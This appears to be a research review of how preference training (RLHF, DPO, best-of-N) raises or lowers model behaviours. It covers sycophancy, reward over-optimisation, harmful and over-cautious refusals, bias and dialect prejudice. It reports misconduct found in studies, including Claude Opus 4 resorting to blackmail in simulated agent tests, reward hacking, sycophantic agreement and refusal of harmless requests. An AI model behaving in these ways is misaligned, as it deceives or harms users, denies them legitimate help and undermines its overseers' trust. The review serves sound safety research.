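The reward gap is the average score of replies with the behaviour minus the average score of replies without it. With a β of 0.1 and a gap of 0.25, flattery would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. Under weak pressure, a developer can therefore predict whether a behaviour will rise or fall by comparing these two averages.

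### Rare replies with very high scores

Average rewards can mislead when optimisation is strong, as the table's last column shows. The reward gap there is −0.95, and flattery becomes rarer at first. But a reply's weight grows exponentially with its reward, so at a β of 2, a flattering reply that scores four points above a candid one has almost 3,000 times its weight. Such replies rise from 0.2% of the base policy's output to about 88% of the trained model's.

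The reversal can also be beneficial. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, replies with the undesired behaviour score higher on average, but a few replies without it score higher still. The behaviour therefore becomes more common under weak optimisation pressure but rarer under strong pressure.

A reward model can look sound on the base policy's usual replies and still give its highest reward to a bad reply that the base policy rarely produces. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), three replies have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated under the base policy because the worst reply is rare there. With enough optimisation pressure, the policy comes to favour the worst reply because its reward is the highest by 0.02. *Real-Time Aligned Reward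 Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

Developers can also apply pressure without changing the model, by drawing N replies and keeping the one that scores highest. For this method, called best-of-N, the change in a behaviour's rate is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. U depends only on the order of the scores, so a reply gains nothing from winning by four points instead of one. Rare replies can still take over, because a larger N makes it more likely that at least one of them is among the candidates. With the scores in the table's last column, flattery would fall from 20% to about 1% at N = 4, then rise to 3% at N = 16, 23% at N = 128 and 86% at N = 1,000.

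### How raters' choices produce a reward gap

The most important comparisons for sycophancy pair a reply that agrees with the user's false belief with one that corrects it. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data, the reward gap equals the average of log[P/(1 − P)] over these pairs.

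This average can be negative even if raters choose the agreeing reply more often than not. If nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreeing replies win 54% of comparisons. But the average is about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. Counting wins may therefore wrongly predict whether agreement becomes more or less common.

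Shapira and colleagues describe a bias towards whatever the user believes. Because it can be present in prompts from both sides of a debate, balancing the number of left-wing and right-wing users in the data would not remove it. Real reward models also fit raters' choices imperfectly, and the paper includes an example in which this misfit reverses the sign of the gap. The sign does not change when the raters' bias is large compared with the misfit.

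### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are with prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the replies with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

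The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts, so optimisation does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic on every question, even though raters are known to like agreement.

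The researchers then applied best-of-N to replies from a different model, which had not been instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. Some success was to be expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the replies. Still, the test shows that a gap measured on artificial replies can predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall with more natural ones.

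A PPO-trained version of this second model was also more sycophantic than its starting point on the full set of prompts. One would not expect this from the 30–40% figure alone, because the total also depends on the size of each gap, how often the starting model agreed, and the reward used to train that model.

The two instructions may have produced replies that differed in more than agreement. Supportive replies might sound warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so some of the gap may reflect style. The reward models were also small compared with those that large developers can train.

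### Whether training runs follow the formula

Best-of-N only selects among existing replies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a covariance prediction in reinforcement learning. They edited reward models to reward headers, lists and other features more or less, then trained six copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model against them, for a total of 54 runs. Before each run, they calculated the covariance between each feature and the edit's change in reward across the model's current replies.

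The predicted direction was right in all 20 cases where the prediction had the same sign for every copy. The covariances accounted for 82% of the standardised change in headers, lists and length after 200 steps. These results exclude two of the eight edited reward models, which had pushed many replies to the length limit. The behaviour changed less than the exact solution implies, and in a separate set of runs it levelled off at about half the expected amount.

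These experiments did not include sycophancy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea, borrowed from population genetics, to misbehaviour. The model's developers measured how common a misbehaviour was after supervised fine-tuning and how its rewards compared with those of alternative behaviours. They used these measurements to predict whether reinforcement learning would amplify or reduce the misbehaviour under different reward functions.

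A behaviour with no reward gap should stay about as common as it was, at least under weak optimisation pressure. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for sycophancy, which persisted without growing when the reward model failed to detect it. The paper suggests that sycophancy would probably have grown if the reward model had rewarded agreement.

### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours sycophancy on some prompts, a developer can subtract a penalty from it. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

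r_corrected = r − λA

on prompts where the user has signalled a false belief. A is 1 if the reply agrees with that belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement is

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

In the worked example with a reward gap of 0.25, λ is also 0.25, and flattery stays at 20%. With a gap of −1, λ is zero, because training already makes flattery rarer. In the case with rare, very high scores, λ is about 1.7 when β is 2.

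Among all policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, the penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. It does not change the relative odds of any two agreeing replies, or of any two correcting ones. But it only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a developer who considers 20% too high would need a larger penalty.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, though it can still rise on some prompts. They tested neither version, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has yet measured whether the smallest penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

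Both versions need a detector that reliably recognises when the user holds a false belief and the reply endorses it. Users often imply their beliefs, and a reply can support one by choosing which facts to mention. If the detector misses this indirect endorsement, optimisation will favour it over open agreement, because it gets the same approval without the penalty. Tests that use the same detector would then understate sycophancy.

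### Raters who judge replies to their own prompts

Raters could favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's false belief. The second reason should matter most when the rater is also the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but do not test, that people who rate replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards and models than independent raters do.

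Anthropic's crowdworkers and ChatGPT's users judged replies in their own conversations, and models trained on ratings from either group showed sycophancy. This doesn't confirm the conjecture, because there was no comparison group. A direct test would give the same pairs of replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to people who didn't, then train a reward model on each set of choices. Independent raters might reduce the bias without eliminating it, because many misconceptions are common enough for a stranger to share.

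### When more optimisation makes replies worse

The covariance formula also applies when g is a reply's true quality. Optimisation improves replies as long as quality and weight have a positive covariance under the base policy. As optimisation pressure grows, bad replies that score highly can shrink this covariance or make it negative. The learned reward then keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

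Researchers had often seen overoptimisation, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimised a language model against each one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score continued to climb.

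Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it erodes. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it on results up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher.

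Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned from ordinary replies that longer is better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random error in the scores would not be enough to explain the decline. If the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, each extra point of score still raises quality by half a point on average.

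In these experiments, the KL penalty stopped the model sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A larger language model reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods such as DPO, so the effect occurs even without a separate reward model.

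Because the gold standard was itself a model, the curves measure only the error in learning from that model's choices, not any difference between raters' choices and what people want.

### How far better reward models help

More preference data raises the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each reward model could produce.

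The peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, much as the largest of M random draws from a bell curve does. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The fitted curves include an added constant, so their percentages differ. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings, so the slowdown is more certain than its exact form. Making about a third of the labels wrong did not change the general shape. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, without using human labels or training a policy.

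Errors among the highest-scoring replies matter most, because optimisation pushes the model towards those replies. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that models trained on simple rubrics for health and finance improved early and then declined rapidly. Models trained on rubrics refined by comparing diverse, excellent replies held their gains for much longer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that a reward model's accuracy on a general benchmark is a good guide to its usefulness for best-of-N, but does not guarantee good results from RLHF.

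The model's replies also change during training, so a reward model that was accurate at the start can become inaccurate later. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even unlimited data from the starting model may not lead standard RLHF to the best policy. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also concludes that over-optimisation still appears across training methods and model sizes.

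In experiments by Wang and colleagues, replacing a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons with one trained on 20,000 or 80,000 improved replies, as judged by two stronger reward models. It also narrowed the gap between learned and true reward, especially with 80,000 comparisons. However, replies became longer and more heavily formatted under every replacement. A developer who wants fewer lists would therefore need to check how the new reward model scores lists, even if it is more accurate overall.

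## Behaviours that preference feedback reduces

Preference feedback has worked best on faults that a rater can see in a single reply, such as ignoring the instruction, adding invented facts to a summary or explaining how to commit a crime. It has done little to reduce biases that show up only across many replies. Its side effects include refusals of harmless requests and less varied writing.

### InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

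Ouyang and colleagues ran the first broad test of preference feedback on requests from real customers. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers compared the replies, scored each from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults. The baselines were GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, and GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only.

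Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the best prompt found for it. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Labelers who had not supplied training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

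InstructGPT also fabricated less often than GPT-3 in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, where a reply should contain only information from the prompt. It added made-up information in 21% of replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is less clear. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section describes the improvement as small. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

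When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model seems to have become better at following instructions about toxicity without becoming less toxic by default.

### Harmful requests and broken rules

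Bai and colleagues tested whether preference feedback can teach a model to refuse, which OpenAI's work on InstructGPT did not test because its labelers put helpfulness first during training. They trained some models only on comparisons for helpfulness and others on comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful replies from the models trained only for helpfulness. The models trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful. Crowdworkers preferred the best of these models' responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn that this may not hold for real tasks.

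Unlike InstructGPT, Anthropic's models had not first trained on written demonstrations. They had only learned to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present. The difference in harmfulness between the two kinds of model is therefore good evidence that the harmlessness comparisons themselves had an effect.

The two goals conflict because a model can avoid all harm by refusing everything. Anthropic's data collection may have made this worse. When crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, each conversation continued from the reply they marked as more harmful. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but Bai and colleagues think it was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

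Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave raters explicit rules for their model, DeepMind's Sparrow. The 23 rules included not making threats and not offering financial advice. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, each rater saw a single rule, tried to make the model break it, and judged whether it had. The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of judgement and used them together in reinforcement learning.

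The best version of Sparrow, which also used best-of-N with eight replies, broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. The rate would presumably be lower in ordinary use, because here a person was deliberately trying to cause a violation. The 8% reflects the separate rule judgements as well as preferences between replies.

Training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attempts to make it break its rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from distressing material. Sparrow could also search the web, and often found convincing support for medical claims or stereotypes. Many of the raters who compared replies had never done the rule task, so they may have chosen rule-breaking replies without realising it.

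### What preference training adds to supervised fine-tuning

Comparisons of InstructGPT with GPT-3 combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to its supervised baseline about 73% of the time. The preference stage therefore made replies better overall, although it also used more prompts and human judgements than the supervised stage.

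The supervised model, which was not trained on preference feedback, was the least toxic model that Ouyang and colleagues tested. But its text fit the prompts least well, and labelers liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate replies, which would have little content that could be toxic.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning alone in Meta's LLaMA 7B, using GPT-4 instead of people to judge the replies. RLHF produced better replies both on prompts like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. Its advantage was clearest on the least familiar prompts, which contained several instructions that built on one another. Summary quality, however, dropped by about the same amount under both methods when the models switched from summarising Reddit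 posts to summarising news articles.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) extended the work of Kirk and colleagues, who had not measured harmful behaviour, to harmful requests. They started with a LLaMA 7B trained only on ordinary instructions, then trained it with several preference methods on a mixture of ordinary and safety comparisons. The table shows how often each model gave harmful information in reply to harmful requests. The training data included comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, but none from BeaverTails or DataAdvisor.

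| Method after supervised fine-tuning | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 replies | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

KTO trains a model on single replies marked as good or bad. A language model classified replies as harmful or not, and people who checked a sample agreed with its safety judgements 98.4% of the time.

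With the same reward model, the model answered 73.9% of harmful DataAdvisor requests under best-of-16 but only 2.0% after PPO. Best-of-16 can choose a refusal only if the supervised model produces one, and that model rarely refused these requests. PPO changes the model's parameters, so training on one prompt can make the model refuse others.

These results show that safety comparisons can teach a model to refuse, but not that comparisons work better than demonstrations, because the supervised stage contained no safety examples. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is not standard.

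*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes training a small prefix to steer an existing model away from toxic text. Supervised training followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieved low toxicity and good fluency. Supervised training alone kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level, while DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

DPO can also fail to change behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use it to stop a one-billion-parameter Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were almost perfect, but the model refused none of the 16 harmful requests held back for testing. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. If a refusal starts with a probability of one in a billion, DPO can make it a thousand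 times more likely and users will still almost never see it.

Preference training can undo refusals that supervised fine-tuning has taught. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a one-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests. They then trained it with DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset rated by GPT-4 rather than by people. Refusals fell by about 32 percentage points on average, but by 24 points when the last part of pretraining had included text about harmful scenarios and how to respond to them.

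### What the reduced behaviours have in common

Preference feedback seems to work well on faults that are visible in a single reply, that occur often on the training prompts, and that raters recognise and dislike. Ignoring the instruction is one such fault. Another is including a fact in a summary when the source doesn't contain it, if the source is short enough to check.

A fault's frequency matters because raters can't penalise it if they never see it. InstructGPT's labelers also marked sexual content, violent content and abuse of protected groups, but these were so rare in replies to customers that the researchers found no statistically significant differences between models. This may explain why toxicity did not fall by default, even though it is easy to spot. Few training prompts contained false premises either, and InstructGPT often accepted them. For example, when asked why it is important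 to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

Developers can make a rare fault more common in the training data by asking people to provoke it, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. Sparrow's base model seldom produced harmful language unless people tried to provoke it. People asked to make the model break a specific rule were also more likely to get a violation of that rule than people told only to cause harm in general, especially for rules that don't readily come to mind, such as the one against financial advice.

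Sparrow's failures fit this explanation too. Raters can see an insult in a single reply, but the researchers had collected relatively few examples of insults. Medical advice backed by a web page may look like a good answer to a rater who doesn't know that the rules forbid it. The explanation is tentative, because these studies did not vary visibility, frequency and recognition separately.

### Bias across many replies

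If the explanation is right, preference feedback should do little about a bias that can't be seen in any single reply. Glaese and colleagues give the example of a model that never insults women but rarely mentions them when someone asks about notable scientists. If raters find a list of three men as good as one that includes a woman, neither list gets a higher reward on average, so the reward does not push the model to change how often it mentions women.

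Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made Anthropic's models write more positively about all groups but did not remove bias. A reader can spot a hostile remark in a single reply, but has to compare many replies to notice that a model writes more warmly about some groups than others.

InstructGPT did not score significantly better than GPT-3 on two bias tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, and it scored as more biased when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Both tests contain pairs of sentences, such as a stereotyped one and its counterpart, and Ouyang and colleagues measured bias by how unequal the model's probabilities for the two were. However, InstructGPT had become more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype, so the measure may have captured confidence as well as prejudice. The measure also did not cover the replies that the model would write.

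Reinforcement learning made Sparrow more biased. Its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, where 0 means that the model favours stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers equally and 1 means that it always favours stereotyped ones. The score also rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on ambiguous questions from BBQ, where the right response is to say that the text doesn't give the answer. It rose in 10 of the 11 categories of people that BBQ covers.

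Much of the BBQ increase seems to come from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often. Suppose that 60% of a model's guesses match a stereotype and 40% go against it, a difference of 0.2. The model's score is 0.05 if it guesses on a quarter of the questions and 0.10 if it guesses on half, even though the same share of its guesses match the stereotype. Raters who prefer a definite answer to "I don't know" could cause this change without ever preferring a stereotype, but the researchers did not test whether that happened.

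Whether raters can see a behaviour in a single reply does not explain every result. Sparrow also did not get better at following its explicit rule against stereotypes, even though a single sentence can break it. Limited data and raters who did not know the rule are more plausible causes in that case.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones. Janiak and colleagues measured this on ordinary instructions. On prompts like those in training, the supervised, PPO and DPO models each refused 1% to 1.5% of the time. On a less familiar set, the supervised model refused 1.4% of the time, the DPO model 2.2% and the PPO model 5.2%. The PPO rate fell to 0.9% when the researchers made the model's word choices less random, so the 5.2% estimate is not stable.

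These rates are low partly because the researchers limited optimisation pressure. False refusals rose steeply when PPO moved the model beyond a KL divergence of about 6 from its starting point. The test prompts were also plainly harmless. A model that rarely refuses them might refuse much more often when a harmless request sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

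Safety demonstrations can also make models refuse too many harmless requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which adding such demonstrations made Llama models safer but had this side effect. Training for longer may not help, since more computation for supervised fine-tuning did not improve the trade-off between safety and refusal in tests reported in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025).

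One remedy is to score helpfulness and harm separately. A method called Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit, and adjusts the penalty for harm during training to maintain the balance. Latif and colleagues use another approach. A language model grades replies to harmless requests from 1, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 5, for a fully helpful one. The reward is

(grade − 1) / 4

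so refusing a harmless request earns nothing. For harmful requests, the reward is higher when the reply gives less harmful help. A model trained on both kinds of request can't earn a high average reward by refusing everything.

### Less varied replies

RLHF can make a model's replies to the same prompt more alike. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured variety in wording, in meaning, and in whether the summaries contradicted one another. RLHF produced much less variety than supervised fine-tuning in wording and meaning, but about the same amount of contradiction. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. In early tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

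Making preferred replies more common naturally reduces variety somewhat. This is useful if the other replies are bad, but a novelist who asks for ten opening lines may want them to differ.

Kirk and colleagues tried to increase variety by raising the KL penalty, but this reduced both quality and variety. Janiak and colleagues had more success with a higher sampling temperature, which makes word choices more random. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 made replies considerably more varied without making them less factual, but it also made them less concise, by 9.8 percentage points for best-of-16 and 6.1 for KTO.

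Developers can also preserve variety before the preference stage. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes GEM, a form of supervised fine-tuning that keeps outputs varied and benefits later reinforcement learning. GEM addresses only part of the problem, since *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety differently.

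### Lower scores on other tasks

Preference training can also weaken abilities that raters did not test, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. InstructGPT initially scored lower than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, choosing plausible endings to short passages, and translating French to English.

To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original pretraining task into reinforcement learning. They added a term to the training objective:

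γ · E[log π(x)]

Here x is a passage of pretraining text, π(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and γ sets the weight of this term. Training with this term optimised for both high rewards and accurate prediction of ordinary text. This reduced the performance losses on every dataset, and the model overtook GPT-3 at choosing endings, but it still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

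The tax also depends on model size. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on a wide range of tasks. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. Results from small models may therefore overstate the tax on large ones. The researchers also trained models for helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation together without making them worse at any of the three.

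### Recent models and many kinds of training

Current models go through so many training stages that it is hard to tell from their final refusal rates what preference feedback alone contributed. Latif and colleagues gave the published stages of OLMo 3 7B harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The stages belong to two branches of training, which produced an ordinary assistant and a model that reasons before it answers. The table gives the share of final answers that a language model judged unsafe.

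| Stage | Assistant, SORRY-Bench | Assistant, AILuminate | Reasoning model, SORRY-Bench | Reasoning model, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Final model | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. DPO then raised the share of unsafe answers in both branches, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. Janiak and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the data differed. OLMo 3's supervised stage already included examples of when not to comply, so the model had few unsafe answers left for DPO to remove. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), one dataset of such examples supplied 10,957 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 2,203 pairs for DPO.

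A model's settings also affect how often it gives unsafe answers. Latif and colleagues tested models from the open Qwen3 family with reasoning mode off and on, leaving their parameters unchanged. Turning the mode on raised unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Two models' refusal rates could therefore differ because of their settings, even if their training was equally effective.

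## Behaviours outside the conversations that raters judge

Developers collect preference feedback on a chosen set of prompts, often conversations. If a behaviour appears only in other settings, raters never judge it. Its covariance with the reward on the training prompts is therefore zero, and preference training can reduce it only if the model generalises from the prompts that raters did judge.

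Models do generalise to some extent. In the experiments by Janiak and colleagues, PPO taught a model to refuse harmful requests from a dataset that supplied none of its training prompts. But the model could still respond to those requests with a refusal message. Suppose the model that reviewed the cover letter is now an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It has access to the user's email account and instructions to find the user a job. A recruiter sends it another applicant's salary by mistake, and using the figure would help the user negotiate. Raters taught the model to point out a wrong company name, but none of them compared two ways of handling this message.

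### Chat feedback and tool use in Claude 4

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own training. It tested models as agents in simulated scenarios where they could do serious harm, such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by the link log skybrian-links.

Anthropic considered three explanations for the behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally encouraged it. It might have spread from other training, such as training for capabilities. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Anthropic now thinks gaps were largely responsible. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the relevant data came from RLHF on ordinary chats and contained no examples of agents using tools.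 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* adds that this training had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat.

More of the same data might not have closed the gap. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal blog summarising Anthropic's findings, a scaled-down version of the training made a small Claude model only slightly less likely to misbehave as an agent before the improvement levelled off.

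Part of Anthropic's remedy was new training examples in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or subverting oversight. In these examples the user faces the dilemma, whereas in the blackmail tests the model itself could do harm. According to the same quoted account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation. Training examples therefore don't have to match the dangerous situation exactly, although this result doesn't show whether raters' comparisons would have worked as well as Anthropic's examples.

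A perfect score on one evaluation also leaves other situations untested. Anthropic later searched a wider range of simulated deployments where an agent's mistakes could plausibly cause harm, and still found models behaving in concerning ways.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Raters can also miss a behaviour in ordinary text if the replies they compare never reveal it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024; later published in *Nature*), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They compared African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, with Standardized American English (SAE).

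The researchers took 2,019 tweets in AAE and their SAE translations. One AAE tweet about waking from a bad dream has "I be so happy" and "cus they be feelin too real", and its SAE version has "I am so happy" and "because they feel too real". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The two versions have the same meaning, so a consistent difference in the probabilities must come from the dialect.

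For each adjective t, the association score is

q(t) = average of log[P(t | AAE text) / P(t | SAE text)]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE. A score of 0.18 means the adjective is about 20% more likely after the AAE text. Hofmann and colleagues call this measure covert because the prompt never mentions race. For the overt measure, the prompt names the racial group. The researchers also tested unrelated tweets in each dialect, since speakers of different dialects often discuss different subjects, and found similar results.

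The adjectives came from studies, begun in 1933, of Americans' racial stereotypes. The language models' covert associations were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in those studies. Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for AAE and 62.1% for SAE. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

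Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to find out what human feedback had changed. Favourability in the table is the average rating, from −2 to 2, of the adjectives that the model associated most strongly with the group or dialect.

| Measure | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of overt stereotypes | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
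| Favourability of overt stereotypes | −0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |
| Favourability of covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |

When the prompt named race, GPT-3's top adjectives for African Americans included "aggressive" and "lazy", and GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". When the prompt gave only text in African American English, both models' lists included "dirty" and "lazy". The overt stereotypes improved and the covert ones did not, so the gap between them grew. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the small rise in strength could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The test also used few measurements, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

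Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers removed the racism they knew about. People who filter training data or rate replies recognise an insulting description of a racial group, but covert racism is less widely known, and developers had no measures against it. A rater choosing between two replies about a cover letter would also not see that the model associates the letter's writer with laziness.

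Feedback may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which reward models often scored African American Language unfavourably and were about 4% less accurate on it on average. Training a model to maximise such a reward would push its replies towards standard English.

### Dialect tests before and after preference training

Developers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on demonstrations as well as human feedback, so comparing it with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Aligning to What?* (2025). They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using DPO and two other preference methods, and measured the model's associations before and after.

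None of the methods changed the covert stereotypes much. After DPO, adjectives' scores for association with AAE on the matched tweets had risen by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. The scores rose by nearly the same amount for favourable and unfavourable adjectives, so the pattern of stereotypes stayed almost intact. Overt associations changed less evenly, with a standard deviation of 0.232. Some of this variation may be noise, because the overt measure relies on a few words for racial groups, while the covert measure averages over thousands of tweets.

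The main result held with a longer training run, different preference data and a different base model, Mistral 7B. Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate the training comparisons into AAE, in case the model needed more exposure to the dialect. The scores shifted slightly further towards AAE, but the overall pattern persisted. This is unsurprising if the comparisons still concerned which reply was more helpful or less harmful, because such comparisons do not train a model in how to judge the person who wrote the prompt.

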